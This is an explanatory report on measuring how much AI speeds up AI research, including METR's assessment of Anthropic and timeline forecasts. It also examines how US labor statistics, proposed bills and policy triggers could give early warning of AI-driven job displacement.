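One way to track this work is to list the tasks in AI research and record how much of each one AI does. Epoch AI proposed such a list, an "O*NET for AI R&D", in June 2026. Anthropic has published a graph of the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation. Like exposure scores, such a list misses bottlenecks between tasks.

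The amount of code that researchers produce is easier to count but also easier to misinterpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analyzed how far faster coding can speed up research when other work is a bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time coding and cannot speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double their output. Extra code may also be worth less, since a team that can test ideas easily will test some it would previously have rejected.

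Companies also ask their researchers how much faster AI makes them, a ratio called uplift. Anthropic's staff informally put theirs at about 12 times, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge uplift.

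METR then tried to measure the result of the work instead of the work itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it spent 11 weeks examining whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

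Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

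Readers cannot check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The redactions matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

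The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Roughly, a rate of 1.9 means 0.9 of extra progress, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of about 1.7. A rate of 1.4 would give 1.3, and the rates of 1.3 and 3 that METR said would not surprise it would give 1.2 and 2.6.

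Lifland and colleagues then asked when AI would reach the level at which a company would rather lose all of its human researchers than its AI ones. They used several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's task-automation graph | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
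| Keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

All of them now expect this level in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The February date deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, even their most aggressive simulation gave less than a 4 percent chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November, so the method relies on a small, unusual set of futures. Results that far from a model's predictions are also a reason to doubt the model, and the group looked for its own mistakes. The overall 2027 forecast is better supported because several simpler methods give the same result, though they share much of the same evidence from one company.

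A faster pace of progress can be converted back into human labor, but the result does not look like a number of workers. Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress and assumes that the growth of computing power did not change. Better algorithms, the other source of progress, must then arrive about two to three times as fast. Researchers need both their own labor and computing power for experiments to find them. If the two matter equally, a common simplifying assumption, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor:

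labor uplift = (speedup in algorithms)², or between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9

Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The weight on labor is the weakest assumption. A 2.5-fold speedup in algorithms requires an uplift of about 4 if labor has a weight of 70 percent, but about 21 if the weight is 30 percent.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people have to divide up the work and wait for each other. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this uplift by hiring any number of people, in which case the work has no worker-equivalent.

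## Official labor statistics as an early warning

A government that wants to help displaced workers cannot wait for an estimate of how many hours of human work AI agents replace, so it has to rely on the statistics it already publishes. The United States has several on employment, hiring and job loss, but statisticians designed them to track the business cycle, and the main ones contain no data on AI.

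### What a warning indicator needs

To serve as an early warning, labor statistics must above all be timely. If AI removes 1 percent of an occupation's jobs every month, statistics that are nine months old will show the start of the decline when nearly 9 percent of the jobs are gone. The statistics must also cover the affected workers, whoever employs them. The agents whose chats Klarna's AI assistant took over worked for suppliers, so a count of Klarna's own employees would have shown no loss.

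An indicator must also be precise enough that random variation doesn't set it off. Suppose a monthly indicator has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 percent. An agency that watched 20 groups of occupations this way should expect 2.4 false alarms a year. It could wait for a larger change before reacting, but it would then take longer to notice a real decline.

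Finally, the indicator needs a link to AI, because many other things affect employment. In July 2026 about 330,000 immigrants lost Temporary Protected Status, which had allowed them to work in the United States. About 200,000 of them were in the labor force, and employers had to dismiss those who had no other work permit. KPMG's *Another negative month* (2026) warned that payrolls could fall sharply as a result, with no rise in the unemployment rate. More workers were affected than US employers said they had cut because of AI in the first 11 months of the year. Anyone who watched only payrolls could mistake such a drop for the effect of automation.

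### The existing series

In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) reviews the federal data sources and finds that they cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. Six of them could serve as warning indicators.

| Series | Sample | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, monthly | About 60,000 households | Less than two weeks after the month ends | Trends in narrow occupations; people who want work but have stopped looking |
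| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, yearly | About 1.1 million workplaces over three years | About a year | Independent contractors; workers' ages |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), monthly | About 16,000 workplaces, of which 7,000 to 8,000 reply | About four weeks | Occupations; jobs that a firm decides not to open |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Nearly all employees, from state wage records | Four to nine months | Occupations; independent contractors |
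| Displaced Workers Survey, every two years | The Current Population Survey's households | Eight months to more than three years | People whom nobody hired |
| Unemployment insurance claims, weekly | Everyone who files | Five days | People who don't qualify or don't file |

None of these series counts people abroad who lose work they did for American companies.

Unemployment claims are the fastest official labor statistic. On August 27, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) reported 203,000 new claims for the week that ended on August 22. Employers' announced AI layoffs averaged about 3,000 a week in 2026, or 1.5 percent of that number, while total claims had changed by 4,000 from one week to the next, so AI layoffs could double without standing out. Many unemployed people also never appear in the claims. Graduates looking for a first job don't qualify, and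 contractors and people who have not worked recently usually don't either. Beech cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply.

The Current Population Survey does count that graduate as unemployed, but only while he or she is looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that 5.8 million people wanted a job in January but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not looked for work in the previous four weeks or were not available to start one. The survey's response rate has also fallen over the past decade.

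JOLTS measures hiring directly, so in principle it is the most promising of the monthly series, but its sample is small and its results change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026) revised June layoffs upward by 19,000, to 1.8 million, a correction about as large as all the cuts that employers blamed on AI in November. Newsroom America carries a Census Bureau notice that the state-level figures are moving from monthly to annual releases, which will make regional hiring slumps harder to spot.

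The occupational wage survey has the best detail on what people do but one of the longest delays. Its figures for May 2025 came out in May 2026, after another year of progress in AI agents. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent over the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The survey also pools three years of replies, which smooths out sudden changes.

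The Displaced Workers Survey seems like the right instrument because it is the only one that records why people lost their jobs. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). That is 746,000 (29 percent) more than in 2021–2023. The total rises to 7.4 million when it includes people who had held their jobs for less time.

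The survey allows three reasons for displacement. Of the 3.3 million displaced workers, 44 percent said their position or shift no longer existed, 33 percent said their workplace had closed or moved, and 23 percent said there was not enough work. AI could be behind any of these answers, but the survey has no category for it. The results are also very late, appearing in August 2026, 43 months after the earliest job losses they cover. If the schedule stays the same, a wave of displacement that began in January 2026 will first show up in the January 2028 survey, with results probably published that summer.

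Unlike the other five, the survey measures what displacement costs the people affected. Among displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. The survey would therefore be useful for judging the damage afterward, but not as an early warning.

### Why layoff counts can miss displacement

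Claims and the Displaced Workers Survey both count only people who lost a job. The simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* shows how far such counts can be from the actual loss of employment. It has 300 people and 25 firms. Each period, an AI system without a position applies to five firms, while people find openings slowly. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and choose a human over an AI system if they cost the same. A firm replaces a person with an AI system only if it would save more in pay over 12 periods than the dismissal costs, which is about two periods' pay.

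If AI costs 80 percent of a person's pay, the firm saves 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 periods' pay and goes ahead. If AI costs 90 percent, it saves only 1.2 and keeps the employee. The simulation ran 30 times at each price, with and without AI:

| Cost of AI relative to a person's pay | Dismissals per run | Fewer people employed | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 22 | 21 | 7.0 |
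| 90% | 0 | 22 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 28 | 9.2 |

At the lowest AI price, the layoff count is almost twice the actual fall in employment, because most of the dismissed workers find another job. Employment falls most when AI costs as much as people. Firms dismiss nobody at that price, but they give AI systems openings that people would have filled as others left. Cheaper AI does less harm overall because it lets firms grow, and people get some of the extra jobs. Firms grow to 312 positions at the lowest price, compared with 277 at the highest.

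The numbers don't apply to a real labor market. In the model, wages never change, the supply of AI applicants is practically endless, and AI has to apply for jobs, whereas a real company buys software. The result at equal cost also depends on advantages that the model gives AI, such as always passing screening and accepting any pay. Cutting AI's applications from five per period to one barely reduced the rise in unemployment, which was still 8.5 points. But in real labor markets, as in the model, dismissing someone costs money and leaving a post empty doesn't, so an employer that would save only a little by using AI will stop hiring long before it starts firing.

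A warning system therefore has to watch hiring, and preferably hiring by occupation. No federal series has both.

### Adding occupations to wage records

Nearly all US employers already report each employee's pay to a state unemployment insurance agency every quarter. The Census Bureau builds the Quarterly Workforce Indicators from these records. The indicators can show that banks hired fewer 23-year-olds, but not whether they hired fewer tellers or fewer programmers, because most states don't collect employees' occupations.

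Goldschlag proposes two ways to fill this gap. States could require employers to report an occupation code, as Washington State already does, or the Census Bureau could match the records to the occupations people write on their federal tax returns. Using tax returns puts no new burden on employers, but it is poorly suited to early warning because the data arrive late. Someone who gets a first job in June 2027 won't report that occupation until the spring of 2028.

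The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) also favors adding occupations to state records, along with hours worked and work locations. The federal government has little direct authority over those records, so Congress would have to require the change, pay states to modernize their systems or offer a common standard. A House committee's draft budget for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department write such a standard. The main objection is the cost to employers, who would have to translate their job titles into official codes. A small firm may not know whether its "growth lead" is a marketing manager or a salesperson.

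Even complete wage records would arrive late. Beech puts the delay at four to six months and Goldschlag at about nine. Goldschlag thinks this is fast enough that the government would not need data from payroll companies such as ADP. That seems too optimistic, because researchers update the ADP figures monthly, and in 2025 and 2026 several generations of AI models came out within nine months.

Another of Goldschlag's proposals would shorten the delay. Employers must report every new hire to the state within 20 days, and states send the reports to a National Directory of New Hires at least twice a month. If the Census Bureau could match the directory to wage records that list occupations, it could count new hires by age and occupation within weeks, which would come closer to an early warning than anything the government publishes now. The Bureau would need access to the directory, which is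 part of the Social Security Administration's data systems.

### Asking employers and workers about AI

In March 2026, nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the agencies that run the national surveys, asking them to add questions on AI to existing surveys because private, academic and press reports gave an uncertain picture of its effects (Government Executive, 2026). In the 2026 budget, Congress had already told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track job loss, creation and displacement from AI.

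The senators wanted JOLTS to cover the occupations of the people employers hire or lose, and the number of hires, postings and layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Goldschlag supports the AI questions because JOLTS could estimate how many jobs are affected, while the Census Bureau asks in its surveys only whether AI raised or lowered employment. He opposes adding occupations to JOLTS because wage records would supply them for far more people.

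The Foundation for American Innovation would leave JOLTS unchanged. The survey form asks for a few totals that a payroll clerk can look up. Asking for the occupation and pay of everyone who joined or left would take much longer, and some of the 7,000 to 8,000 businesses that reply each month might stop. With so few replies, each firm that drops out adds noise to the national hiring figures, which are valuable with or without AI. This is a convincing argument against asking about occupations. But a single question on whether the firm uses AI would take little time to answer and would let statisticians compare hiring at users and non-users every month. Asking how many layoffs AI caused would bring in the same guesses and excuses that make employers' announcements unreliable.

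The Census Bureau could also learn more from data it already has. It asks businesses whether they use AI and holds their employees' wage records, but it does not publish the two together. Goldschlag recommends linking them so that researchers could see how hires and departures differ between firms that use AI and firms that don't, by industry and eventually by occupation. The linked data would not prove that AI caused the differences, but it would be better than exposure scores, which are only guesses about who uses AI.

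The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three monthly questions for workers to the Current Population Survey: whether they used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. A longer yearly set would ask how many extra hours they would need without AI and whether their immediate team had grown or shrunk. Because the same people also report their jobs, hours and pay, researchers could compare each person's AI use with changes in all three. The questions about AI use would cover only people who still have jobs, so they would miss a department whose work had been taken over entirely by AI agents.

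### The bills and the research hub

Several proposals in Washington would turn parts of this list into law or policy. As of early December 2026, none of the bills appears to have passed.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | Make the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect data on AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, employment, wages, hours and contracting | A House committee approved it in June 2026, with no reported vote by the full House since |
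| AI DATA Act | Put JOLTS and other surveys into law, require quarterly AI questions to businesses for ten years and a yearly report | Senate proposal from 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Add questions on AI to federal surveys | Introduced in December 2025, subject of a Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| S. 4476 | Let AI providers and large customers report usage voluntarily | Introduced in April 2026 |
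| AI Workforce Hub | Combine government and private data at the Labor Department | Announced in July 2025, still in preparation in August 2026 |

The AWARE Act has advanced furthest. Tim Walberg, the Republican who chairs the House Education and Workforce Committee, introduced it on June 22. His office's *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026) presents it as a way to guide training and education. The committee approved it on June 25 by 19 votes to 14, with one Democrat in favor, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. The bill covers contracting, which is an advantage because companies often use contractors for the work that AI takes over first. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have 18 months to start, so if the bill became law in January 2027, the first data might not arrive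 until the second half of 2028.

Sen. Mark Kelly's AI DATA Act is more modest and probably easier to carry out. *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), from his office, points out that no law expressly requires some of the main labor surveys, including JOLTS, which leaves them vulnerable. The bill would protect them and keep the business survey's AI questions going for a decade. A warning system most needs a long, unchanged series, because nobody can recognize an unusual year without many ordinary ones to compare it with. The bill would not add occupations to any series.

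In describing the PREPARE Act, Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) says existing statistics too often fail to show how tasks within occupations are changing. At the Senate hearing in July, experts said that AI might do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment. If they are right, a count of jobs would miss most of the change.

The Labor Department's hub could be the fastest of these projects because it needs no new survey. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* describes a research lab that will combine public and private data on demand for jobs and skills. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, promised the hub in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). He gave a similar timeline in June in CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights*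 (2026), and added that many of the companies involved had never shared such data before. In August, Beech still described the hub as a plan.

Companies that share data voluntarily can also stop sharing it. Goldschlag warns that a firm may decide at any point that providing public statistics is no longer in its interest. A warning system cannot depend on a series that might end just when the data look bad for the company supplying them.

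Two states have acted on their own. Moon's *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that the governor and the state's employment department started the tracker in June. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, but it was still waiting for the governor's signature in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). An industry-backed task force has also called for better data. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) said in May that the data needed to follow AI's effects in real time did not exist at the necessary scale or quality. The task force's final report makes 19 recommendations for government and industry to act on, ideally within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes'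 *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*.

### Payroll data in other countries

British employers report to the tax authority every time they pay their staff. The Office for National Statistics uses these reports to publish a monthly count of employees by age, region and industry, with a first estimate within weeks of the month's end. American wage records cover a similar range of employees but arrive months later. Neither source includes occupations. The first British estimates can also be far off. The first estimate for May 2025 showed a loss of 109,000 employees, which the office revised to 25,000 a month later. A government that acted on the first figure would have responded to a loss more than four times the revised one.

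Countries are hard to compare because each words its survey questions differently. In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the same questions to more than 6,000 firms in six countries, including the United States. Beech cites its finding that 90 percent of the American firms used software that does some of a manager's work, such as giving instructions or evaluating staff. This finding doesn't show whether any managers lost their jobs to the software.

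### How a trigger works

With a suitable series, a government could set a trigger, a rule that starts a policy automatically when a statistic passes a threshold. The best-known model is the Sahm rule for recessions. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 so that the government could send money to households as soon as a recession began, without waiting for Congress to agree that there was one. The rule gives a signal when

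(three-month average of the unemployment rate) − (lowest such average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its low from the previous 12 months. Averaging removes some of the monthly noise, and comparing the average with a recent low lets the rule work whether unemployment is normally 4 percent or 7 percent. Applied to past data, the rule signaled every US recession since 1970 within a few months of its start. In July 2024, the average reached 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because many people, including recent immigrants, had entered the labor force and were still looking for jobs.

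Unemployment would be a poor basis for an AI trigger, because it barely reacts to a slow, steady loss of jobs. With Meng and Chen's assumptions (a quarter of lost jobs lead to unemployment, and 45 percent of unemployed people leave it each month), the extra unemployment in exposed occupations soon settles at

extra unemployment = monthly job loss × 0.25 ÷ 0.45.

If a group of occupations loses 5 percent of its jobs a year, its unemployment rate rises by only 0.23 percentage points and then stays level, however long the decline continues. The group would have to lose about 11 percent of its jobs every year for its rate to rise by the threshold of half a point. If the group made up a quarter of the workforce, it would have to lose more than 40 percent a year to raise the national rate by that much.

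Hiring reacts much sooner than employment. Suppose an occupation employs 100 young people and normally hires 30 a year. If employers cut hiring by a third, the drop in hires is immediate, but employment is only 10 percent lower after a full year. A trigger could therefore track the ratio of hires aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations to hires of the same age elsewhere, and go off when that ratio falls a set distance below its high of the past year.

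Whether the trigger must identify AI as the cause depends on the policy it starts. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program offered workers training and income support only if the Labor Department found that foreign trade had contributed to their job loss. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* suggests this program as a starting point for helping workers displaced by AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers unemployment insurance, which exists in all 50 states and pays laid-off workers regardless of the cause.

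The Argument has the better case on income support, because a person without wages needs money whether or not AI caused the layoff, and officially investigating each layoff takes time. But unemployment insurance reaches few people who were never hired, and Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that it was meant for temporary loss of income, not for lasting changes in the kinds of work available. A tax on AI or a limit on its use, by contrast, would need good evidence that AI caused the losses, since neither would help workers harmed by high interest rates. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the scale of displacement is no excuse for failing to help workers now, which supports starting some policies without any trigger.

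### Testing a trigger on past data

To backtest a trigger, an analyst applies it to past data and records when it would have given a signal. The analyst has to fix the rule first, because adjusting the threshold, age group and list of occupations afterward makes it easy to find a version that fits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories could provide a fixed list of occupations, but they depend partly on O*NET's occupation descriptions. Beech reports that these descriptions come from an average of only 71 responses per occupation, some collected as early as 2006.

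A test of labor statistics as an early warning should use the figures that the government had at the time, not the later revisions. In the revised British data, May 2025 looks like an ordinary bad month, so a test using those data would miss the false alarm that the original figures caused.

Data from before late 2022 can show how often a rule gives false alarms, because any signal in that period must be false. A trigger set at a 10 percent gap between young workers in exposed industries and the comparison groups would have given false alarms after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when the gap reached 15 and 18 percent. It would have given almost none in the calmer three-year periods between 2004 and 2019. But those 16 years contain only about five separate three-year periods, too few to tell a rule that errs every 20 years from one that errs every 50. The analyst could require that the Sahm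 rule has not signaled a recession, but the trigger would then ignore recessions, including any in which employers used the slump to replace staff with AI.

Estimating how often the trigger would miss real displacement is harder. No wave of job losses from AI agents has happened yet, so the analyst has to add an artificial one to the historical data. If the gap widens by one point a month, it takes ten months to reach 10 percent, and a three-month average adds about one more. The signal then comes 15 to 20 months after the decline began if the wage records are four to nine months old, or 12 months after if the data are one month old. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent would bring the signal five months earlier but cause more false alarms.

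### When firms shape what they report

Backtests assume that people will keep reporting as they did in the past, but a policy trigger gives them a reason to change. Employers would gain by describing layoffs as restructuring if a signal led to a tax on AI, and by blaming AI if it led to retraining subsidies. By early 2026, no employer was known to have ticked the automation box on New York's layoff notices, even though doing so had no consequences.

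Fixed thresholds also give firms a reason to keep layoffs just below them. New York requires notice when a layoff affects 33 percent of the workforce or at least 250 employees at one site, according to OnLabor. A company with 1,000 people at a site can dismiss 240 of them without giving notice. It can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, which never requires notice.

Job postings can be distorted in a similar way. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online listings were for positions that companies never meant to fill. A company that wanted to appear to be hiring could keep such listings online at little cost. Jobs filled through referrals, meanwhile, never appear in the listings.

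Wage records are harder to manipulate, because states use them to decide who gets unemployment benefits and employees can complain if their pay is missing. A company can still avoid them by first replacing employees with contractors or foreign suppliers, and then replacing those with AI. Tax forms that record payments to American contractors would reveal part of that shift, but researchers usually have to wait one to two years to use them.
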